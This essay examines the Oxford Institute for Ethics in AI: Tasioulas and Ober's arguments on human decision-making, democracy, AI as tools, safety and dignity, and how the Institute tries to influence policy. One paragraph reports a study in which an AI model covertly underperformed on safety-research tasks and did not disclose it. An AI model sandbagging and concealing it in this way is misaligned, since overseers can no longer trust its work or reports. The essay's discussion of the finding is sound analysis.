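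Such a right does have some political support. *The right to human decision* lists the African Union, Canada, China, the EU, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay among those that have endorsed it, many of them in ethics guidelines, which are easy to adopt and to drop. The White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, the American guideline that Shany relied on in 2023, is now defunct.

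In 2023 Shany suggested that a resolution of the UN Human Rights Council could speed things up. On 6 October 2026 the Council adopted Resolution 63/15, its first detailed resolution devoted only to AI and human rights, without a vote. In the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law?*, Shany quotes the preamble, which calls for "meaningful human oversight", transparency, accountability and access to remedies. He welcomes the resolution but says it falls short in several ways. La Télé's *IA : le Conseil des droits de l'homme alerte sur les risques humains* (2026) reports that the resolution also requires a human to control any decision involving AI.

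Oversight and control are weaker than a right to a human decision. An official who checks one benefits claim in a hundred might oversee the system meaningfully, but a machine still decides the other ninety-nine claims, and those claimants cannot insist on a human decision.

### Why citizens should control AI

The same concern for procedure leads Tasioulas to democracy. He and Ober defend it partly for its results. Aristotle compared a large assembly to a potluck dinner, which can be better than a meal from a single host because everyone brings something different. A diverse public likewise has more knowledge and experience than a small group of experts.

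Their other argument is that governing together respects citizens as free and equal. If experts make all the important choices, they treat everyone else as children, even if they choose well. This argument matters more as AI improves. If an AI system made better policy than any parliament, the argument from results would count against democracy, but the system would not make people equal partners in governing themselves.

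Ober and Tasioulas want citizens to do much more than vote every few years. In ancient Athens, a council of 500 citizens chosen by lottery set the agenda for an assembly of 6,000 to 8,000. They suggest that AI could make something similar possible in a large country by selecting random panels, giving each citizen the same information in a form that suits them, and measuring support for rival proposals. Whoever controlled the software would control what citizens hear and which proposals reach them. Ober and Tasioulas recognise that an elite could capture the system and want responsible people to monitor it. They also admit that AI can't make citizens want to take part.

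In November 2026, AI industry leaders argued publicly about whether humans should hand decisions over to AI. Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some employees of the AI company Anthropic think humanity will give decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI said humans should stay in charge. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

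Amodei's distinction is useful, but sentencing falls on both sides of it, because it is a task with a clear beginning and end and also part of governing. Having "humans in charge" is also not enough for democracy if those humans are a few executives. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the Human Rights Council that September that a handful of men held almost unlimited power over AI, as The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) reports.

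### Intelligent tools and Aristotle's slaves

Ober and Tasioulas think AI systems should be "intelligent tools", a phrase they take from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dennett contrasted tools with colleagues, and Ober and Tasioulas extend the contrast to friends, lovers and fellow citizens. They think people should decide what is worth doing and AI should help them do it.

Ober and Tasioulas find a warning in Aristotle's defence of slavery. His "natural slaves" were supposed to have enough reason to carry out a master's plan but not enough to choose good ends for themselves. Yet he admitted that observers couldn't tell these people from anyone else. Ober and Tasioulas explain that he persisted because he thought a good community needed the labour, and that doing it under orders would prevent citizens from becoming virtuous. He therefore needed some people to be suited to servitude.

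They conclude from this that we should not try to build AGI. A machine that truly matched human reason would probably have moral status, and using it as a tool would repeat Aristotle's mistake. The story also gives us reason to distrust any theory of a worker's mind that suits whoever wants the work done. That applies to AI companies and to philosophers who would like AI to remain a tool.

Tasioulas still doubted the prospect of AGI in 2024. He and Ober did not rule it out but called it far-fetched, citing language models' lack of common sense and blunders no normal person would make. These doubts have proved to be poor forecasts. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Its AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* Whether or not such systems count as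 AGI, their limits are no longer a safe basis for an ethical argument.

Ober and Tasioulas also held that AI pursues the goals people give it, without being able to consider whether it should. That is now harder to say with confidence. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, OpenAI (2026) found that one of its models completed about 10 per cent of the graded items when the work was presented as safety research, against 16 per cent when the same kind of work was presented as capabilities research. The model did not disclose the difference, which was associated with its ethical doubts about the work. Ordinary tools don't behave this way, though the finding doesn't prove that the model reasons morally.

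The arguments from solidarity and equal citizenship still hold, because they never depended on what machines can do. The warning about slavery also still holds and has become more urgent.

### Whether safety should come first

Ober and Tasioulas criticise governments for organising AI policy around safety, as the United Kingdom did at its Bletchley Park summit in 2023. They think the word "safety" directs attention to death and injury and away from privacy, discrimination and dignity at work. In their view, it also leaves out the good that AI is supposed to do, and makes contested choices between values look like technical problems for experts.

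They consider the fear that AI will destroy humanity "seriously over-hyped". They doubt that a true AGI would be so morally obtuse as to kill everyone to make paper clips, and they associate the fear with utilitarians who give people thousands of years from now the same weight as people alive today. They also find it disturbing to speak of "controlling" beings that might have rights.

Someone who puts catastrophic risk first needs none of these assumptions. A disaster that killed everyone now alive would violate billions of people's rights and end every friendship, achievement and democracy on the pluralist's list. Nobody could correct it afterwards, as a government can correct a biased hiring system. Even a chance of one in a thousand would be far more than we accept from a bridge or an aeroplane. Defining a true AGI as morally sensitive does not remove the danger, because a system that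 can do great harm without moral understanding is just as dangerous whatever we call it. A concern for human rights can also lead to this position. In the same speech in September 2026, Türk said that advanced AI could pose an existential risk, and called for international red lines.

This reply defeats the charge of hype unless Ober and Tasioulas can show that the probability is tiny, which they do not try to do. But it doesn't make safety the only aim of regulation, because a perfectly safe system might still be used to spy on workers or sentence prisoners. Citizens would also still have to decide how much benefit to give up for safety. The worry about controlling beings with rights is also a reason to be cautious about building them, so on that point the two sides want much the same thing.

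### Dignity, and whether AI could have it

Tasioulas understands dignity as the inherent worth of every human being. He uses Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun* to test one account of it. The novel's robot narrator suggests that people are special because others love them. Tasioulas replies that love could hardly give anyone worth unless the people who love already had worth themselves, and that people whom nobody loves would have none. Some philosophers appeal instead to God's equal love for everyone, which raises its own difficulties. Tasioulas hopes dignity can be explained within the natural world, and thinks our rational capacities help give humans a higher dignity than other beings we know.

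Under Harcourt, the Institute now asks what is unique to human beings. The question matters for solidarity, which depends on a shared condition, but it matters less for dignity than it may seem. Tasioulas accepts that animals may have a dignity of their own, so humans can have dignity without being the only ones who do. If reason is what raises human dignity above that of animals, a machine that reasoned as well as we do would have at least some claim to that higher dignity.

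Others think AI systems deserve some protection before anyone can answer such questions, because we don't know whether they can suffer, companies run them in enormous numbers, and some precautions are easy to take. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status. In October 2026 it announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards them, Business Standard reported in *Can AI 'feel' pain?* Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, argues that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer. TechSpot reported in December that he also thinks training models to believe their welfare matters will make them very hard to control.

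Suleyman's worry is a good reason to be careful about what models learn about themselves, but it isn't an argument against a rule about how people treat them. Such a rule is also compatible with using AI as a tool, just as people can ride horses and still have duties not to be cruel to them. Ober and Tasioulas mostly write as if an AI system must be either an instrument or something close to a slave, but the systems of 2026 may turn out to be neither.

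## How the Institute tries to change what people do

The Institute for Ethics in AI wants its research to make "a real difference in the world beyond the academy". Arguments about sentencing or work make no such difference until a court, an employer or a legislature acts on them. The Institute does not appear to have published a theory of change, meaning an account of the steps by which its activities should lead to that difference. The version below is a reconstruction from its public statements and from Tasioulas's essays and interviews.

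| What the Institute does | Whom it reaches first | What has to happen for it to work |
|---|---|---|
| Creates permanent posts and trains doctoral students | Academics | Graduates find jobs that use their training, and people outside universities come to rely on the field |
| Writes for the public and holds open events | Citizens | People reason better about AI afterwards, and politicians respond to their conclusions |
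| Appoints fellows, publishes white papers, teaches executives and advises governments | Officials and company leaders | They have both the power to act on the advice and a reason to do so |
| Builds software | Developers and users | A philosophical idea survives translation into code, and people choose to use the result |

### Advice without authority

In *To the shoemakers and the ship-builders*, Tasioulas says the most basic thing the humanities can do is remind people that they have a choice about AI. He objects to Mustafa Suleyman's description of AI as a coming wave that obeys a nearly immutable law. Steam and nuclear power also developed through human decisions, and people with other values could have decided differently. Once people see that they have a choice about AI, they can ask who should make it.

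Tasioulas doesn't think philosophers should settle these questions, and told the Blog of the APA that they have "no political authority" to do so. They can explain what is valuable in democracy or the rule of law, so that people stop using those words only to attack opponents. They can also show by example that people can reason about disagreements over values.

The essay's title refers to Plato, who noticed that people with a real skill, such as making shoes, tend to overestimate what else it qualifies them to judge. Tasioulas directs this warning at AI scientists, but it applies equally to philosophers. He partly admits this when he says that his own discipline has often promoted the formal, systematising ethics he rejects.

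He therefore thinks public philosophy must give citizens opportunities to work out their own views and test them against other people's, as well as offering accessible writing and civil debate. An hour's lecture followed by ten minutes of questions would not meet that standard.

In practice, informing a decision is harder to separate from making it than Tasioulas suggests. A philosopher who helps draft a government's AI principles has no more votes than anyone else, but far more influence over the wording than almost any voter.

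### Posts and students

By 2022 the Institute had filled three of its five planned professorial posts and had four postdoctoral researchers. Tasioulas recognised that good students would hesitate to specialise in AI ethics if only one university might employ them. The Institute therefore joined colleagues at the Australian National University, Harvard, Princeton, Stanford and Toronto in the Philosophy, AI, and Society Network, which planned an annual conference and a colloquium for doctoral theses. The Institute's directory entry also lists doctoral scholarships and a student essay prize named after the philosopher Bernard Williams.

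Undergraduate teaching could reach many more people. Tasioulas told Pickles in 2020 that students of any subject, from classics to medicine, should be able to study the ethics of AI as part of their degrees. That would depend on other faculties, which have an interest in protecting their own syllabuses.

The posts are the Institute's most secure achievement and should outlast any director or fashion in policy, but they are only the first step. It would be useful to know how many former students now work for regulators, companies or other universities, and whether anyone there listens to them. The Institute could easily start by publishing a list of where its graduates went. Medical ethics took decades to become influential, so it would be unfair to expect much yet from an institute that launched in 2021.

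### Reaching the public

The Institute for Ethics in AI had listed 26 past events on its Eventbrite page by August 2025, probably an incomplete total. Its members also reach people who would never attend a seminar. Its *Latest news* announces a book and a TED talk by the philosopher Carissa Véliz about the power of prediction, and a project with the BBC on young people's trust in AI.

Tasioulas's example of good practice is the Lyceum Project, a public event in Athens on 20 June 2024. About 500 people heard philosophers, computer scientists, entrepreneurs and policymakers discuss Aristotle and AI, and the Greek prime minister, Kyriakos Mitsotakis, also spoke. Tasioulas and Ober wrote their white paper for the event. The day was mostly talks and panels, so it only partly met his standard. A youth dialogue that evening at the site of Aristotle's school seems to have come closer to it.

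Attendance shows that people were interested, but it doesn't show whether they reasoned better afterwards. The organisers of such a day could ask people the same questions in the morning and the evening, including whether they can fairly state a view they reject. That would test something close to what Tasioulas wants. In 2022 he said his ultimate measure of success was some contribution to a culture in which free and equal citizens deliberate about AI and other grave threats. No single institute could prove it had brought this about, so the Institute also needs smaller measures.

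### The Accelerator Fellowship Programme

The Institute's main attempt to reach governments and companies directly is the Accelerator Fellowship Programme. The University of Oxford's *Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI launches Accelerator Fellowship Programme* describes a five-year scheme to influence regulation, industry practice and public awareness, with funding from the Stephen A. Schwarzman Foundation. Caroline Green, the Institute's director of research, leads the programme.

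The first four fellows were already well known. They were Yuval Shany; Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office; Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against bias in AI; and Cass Sunstein, who co-wrote *Noise*. By October 2026 the Institute's *Fellows* page listed fifteen people, including a strategist for an American alliance of domestic workers, an artist who explores AI in therapy and the care of old people, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister. Stuart Russell, whose ethics Tasioulas had criticised for years, is now a senior fellow.

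The selection rules favour people who already have some influence. On its *Join us* page, the Institute asks for projects that are under way, with partners, a delivery plan and indicators of impact. It excludes early-stage proposals and purely "blue-skies" research. Applicants with a doctorate need at least two peer-reviewed publications and a research grant, and others need at least seven years' professional standing.

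For 2026/27 the Institute wanted three or four new fellows, for six or twelve months each. Fellows receive £2,000 a month, can work remotely, and manage their own time without formal supervision. Four fellows on full-year awards would cost £96,000 in stipends, plus travel and any project expenses. The Institute closed applications three days early because so many people applied.

This is an inexpensive way to get involved in promising work, but it makes the programme's contribution hard to identify. A fellow who arrives with partners and a plan may well have succeeded without Oxford. Comparing fellows with shortlisted applicants who narrowly missed a place would be a fair test, but with so few fellows a year, it would take a long time to learn much.

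Shany's project shows how hard it is to attribute a policy change to the Institute's work. He has been asking whether the world needs an international bill of human rights for AI. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *All Pages* index records consultations in Oxford, Geneva, Harvard, Pretoria and London, further discussions in Southeast Asia, and his white paper. In October 2026, the UN Human Rights Council adopted a resolution on AI and human rights, which Shany has since assessed for the Institute's blog. This is the kind of change the programme aims for, but the order of events doesn't show that his work caused it. A delegation's draft that borrowed from the white paper, or a diplomat who credited the consultations, would be good evidence that it did.

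Buolamwini went on a world tour with *Coded Bias*, a documentary about bias in facial recognition, and released a report with the Algorithmic Justice League on how the Transportation Security Administration, which runs American airport security, uses the technology. The tour could change what audiences think, and the report could change how the agency treats passengers, but the screenings and publication are not evidence that either has happened.

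A third project brought people together to discuss copyright. After two workshops on AI and creativity, an Oxford consultation urged the government not to set the creative industries against big technology companies. The value of this advice depends on whether ministers can find a policy that both sides will accept.

### Software, executives and the safety movement

Philipp Koralus, a professor of philosophy and AI, directs the Human-Centered AI Lab. Its open-source tools could influence people who never read a white paper by putting philosophical ideas into the software they use. Outsiders can also inspect the choices built into open code, though few users will. Publishing code, like publishing an article, does not by itself show that anyone has changed what they do. To judge the results, we would need to know how many people use the tools and whether they make better decisions or merely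 like the tools.

The lab also brings the Institute closer to the AI industry. According to the Institute's *Latest news*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave the second lecture in a series the lab runs with the Cosmos Institute.

In 2026 the Institute launched a paid course for executives. Its announcement, *Institute launches new Oxford Executive Programme in Ethical AI Leadership*, gives the dates as 10–12 November and limits the course to 20 participants. They were to study bias in hiring and what leaders owe people harmed by an AI system, take part in a simulation about AI and the workforce, and bring a current problem from their own work. The Institute could check the results simply by asking each participant six months later what they had done about that problem.

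More surprisingly, the Institute has become an affiliate of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, whose president is Russell. According to the CDAC Network, another affiliate, the association emerged in the aftermath of the Bletchley Park summit. Ober and Tasioulas had criticised that summit's focus on safety.

Much of this apparent change of direction began under Tasioulas. In 2022 he was already planning a summer academy for "key decision-makers", so the executive course carries out an old idea. The technical side also dates from the launch, and the Institute appointed Sunstein while Tasioulas was still director, although Tasioulas had argued against *Noise*. Inviting opponents in is sensible for an institute that believes in reasoned disagreement.

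The Institute's emphasis has changed, both in its research headings and in its mission, which now mentions safety by name. Affiliation doesn't commit anyone to Russell's ethics, and closer contact with people who study catastrophic risk is welcome when AI is advancing so fast. But the early agenda also included the question of who should control AI, which making models safer or chief executives better informed doesn't settle.

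### One case of advice: Greece

Several people connected with the Institute have advised governments. According to the University of Oxford, Michael Parker, a member of the Institute's early steering group, advised the National Health Service on the ethics of its Covid contact-tracing app. Nigel Shadbolt, the Institute's senior scientist, sits on the council that advises the British prime minister on science and technology. Both had distinguished careers elsewhere, so the Institute can't take much credit for these roles. The Institute has also published white papers with the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which helps to manage the Canadian public service. A government body seems more likely to use a paper it has helped publish.

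The Greek case is easier to trace. In November 2023 the prime minister's office set up a committee to plan a national AI strategy, and Tasioulas was one of two philosophers on it. A year later the committee published its report, *A Blueprint for Greece's AI Transformation* (Daskalakis, Drakopoulos and colleagues, 2024), which sets out eight guiding principles. The first four are human dignity, human flourishing, pluralism and participation.

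The resemblance to Tasioulas's work goes beyond these headings. The committee describes AI as a tool that should help people realise their human capabilities, and rejects replacing human effort solely to cut costs. It wants policymakers to weigh several kinds of value and to draw on humanistic as well as scientific expertise. It suggests using AI to help citizens deliberate in large numbers. It cites an article by Green and Tasioulas and the white paper by Ober and Tasioulas when it warns that the EU's AI Act may not adequately protect fundamental rights.

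The committee also recommended a global forum on AI ethics in Greece, with an annual high-level meeting, and cited the Lyceum event in support. Tasioulas was pleased, but he had helped organise the event, written the paper and sat on the committee. The recommendation is therefore better evidence of what a philosopher can achieve as a committee member than of the argument having persuaded outsiders.

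Other parts of the report fit his views badly. Tasioulas sums up humanistic ethics as "three Ps": pluralism, participation, and the value of processes as well as outcomes. The report gives process the least weight in its chapter on justice, where the committee suggests that automating "the calculation of prison sentences" could make courts more consistent. The committee may have meant only the arithmetic of working out a term, and it insists on the right to a fair trial. But Tasioulas doesn't think greater consistency would make up for losing a human judge.

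The committee also proposed that Greece lead in creating "safe harbours", which protect developers from some liability while they test AI in real settings. The fields it listed as suitable include migration and border control, where the people affected have little power to object. A report with about a dozen authors must contain compromises, and outsiders can't tell which ones Tasioulas resisted.

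The connection weakens once the report reaches the government. When the committee presented its proposals to Mitsotakis, attracting high-technology investment was among the main subjects, according to Naftemporiki's *High-Level Advisory Committee on AI proposes 6 flagship projects*. The OECD lists a 2026 Greek law that puts the EU's AI Act into effect, but Greece had to do that as a member state. In May 2026 Mitsotakis proposed a constitutional clause requiring AI to serve "the freedom of the individual and the prosperity of society", as AP's *Greece, birthplace of democracy, seeks to put humanity ahead of AI* (2026) reported. Tasioulas could welcome that, as could almost anyone, but the wording is too general to show whose idea it was. His ideas clearly reached a national strategy, but it is much less clear that they have changed what the Greek state does.

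### Schwarzman's money

Critics objected to the Institute's funding before it had a director. In 2019 students, academics, councillors and residents signed an open letter against Oxford's acceptance of Stephen Schwarzman's gift. Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, first counted 42 signatories and later, in *‘Oxford Against Schwarzman’ anticipates billionaire’s arrival with new call to action* (2019), more than 100. They said the money came from the "exploitation and disenfranchisement of vulnerable people". They also accused Oxford of "already cleaving to Schwarzman's preferences", as quoted in the Yale Daily News. According to The Isis' *too close for comfort* (2019), they wanted full details of how the university had reached its decision, and democratic procedures for future gifts.

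Louise Richardson, then the vice-chancellor, asked whether Oxford should turn down the biggest gift in modern times when it would help hundreds of academics and thousands of students. Those benefits matter, but they don't address the complaint about where the money came from or the request for openness. A large benefit can justify taking money with a troubling history, but people can only judge whether it does if they know what the university considered.

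The better defence of the Institute's independence is that its posts are secure. A professor in an established job doesn't need to please a donor to keep it, and Tasioulas's writing doesn't suggest that he is trying to. In the shoemakers essay he complains that a crude utilitarianism, which uses wealth as a proxy for satisfied preferences, has helped to legitimise profit-maximisation by companies. The fellows also include a campaigner against biased AI and a representative of domestic workers, who are unlikely choices for an institute trying to please a financier.

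This defence does not cover the fellowship programme. Schwarzman's foundation is funding the programme for five years, and whoever runs it may hope for a renewal. The main danger is that staff will avoid a topic or choose a less awkward fellow, which nobody outside would notice. Censorship of a paper is a lesser danger. Schwarzman's firm, Blackstone, invests so widely that it is bound to have some stake in how governments regulate AI. The Institute could reduce the worry by publishing the terms of the grant and saying who chooses the fellows.

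Secure posts also don't stop Schwarzman from gaining prestige through the Institute. His name is on the building, and the better the work done there, the more credit he gets. An independent institute may make him look more respectable than a compliant one would. Academic freedom won't satisfy anyone who thinks he should not have that credit, and Oxford can only reply that the work is valuable enough to justify it.

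### Leaders in the room

Tasioulas complains that elites in companies and bureaucracies, often well shielded from democratic control, decide which values AI systems will follow. Yet the Institute offers "high-level stakeholders" a place to meet. It selects participants for its *Ethical AI Leadership Programme* partly for seniority, typically asks for at least ten years' experience, and promises confidentiality. The course discusses workers' rights, and the head of a trade union could qualify for it, but a warehouse worker whose shifts are set by an algorithm could not.

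The obvious reply is that these leaders are making decisions about AI now, and it would be perverse to refuse to help them think those decisions through. Confidentiality may also encourage an executive to admit that a system has gone wrong. The course covers power as well as values, and it gives participants no new authority.

That justifies teaching leaders, but it doesn't make the teaching democratic. A chief executive who leaves Oxford with a better understanding of what workers are owed can still ignore those workers, who won't know what anyone said there. On Tasioulas's own principles, the people affected should take part as equals and not only as the subject of a case study. The Institute could reserve some of the 20 places for employees, patients or benefit claimants, waive their fees, and publish the problems discussed without naming the organisations. The executives might find the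 conversation less comfortable, but they would hear from people affected by their decisions.
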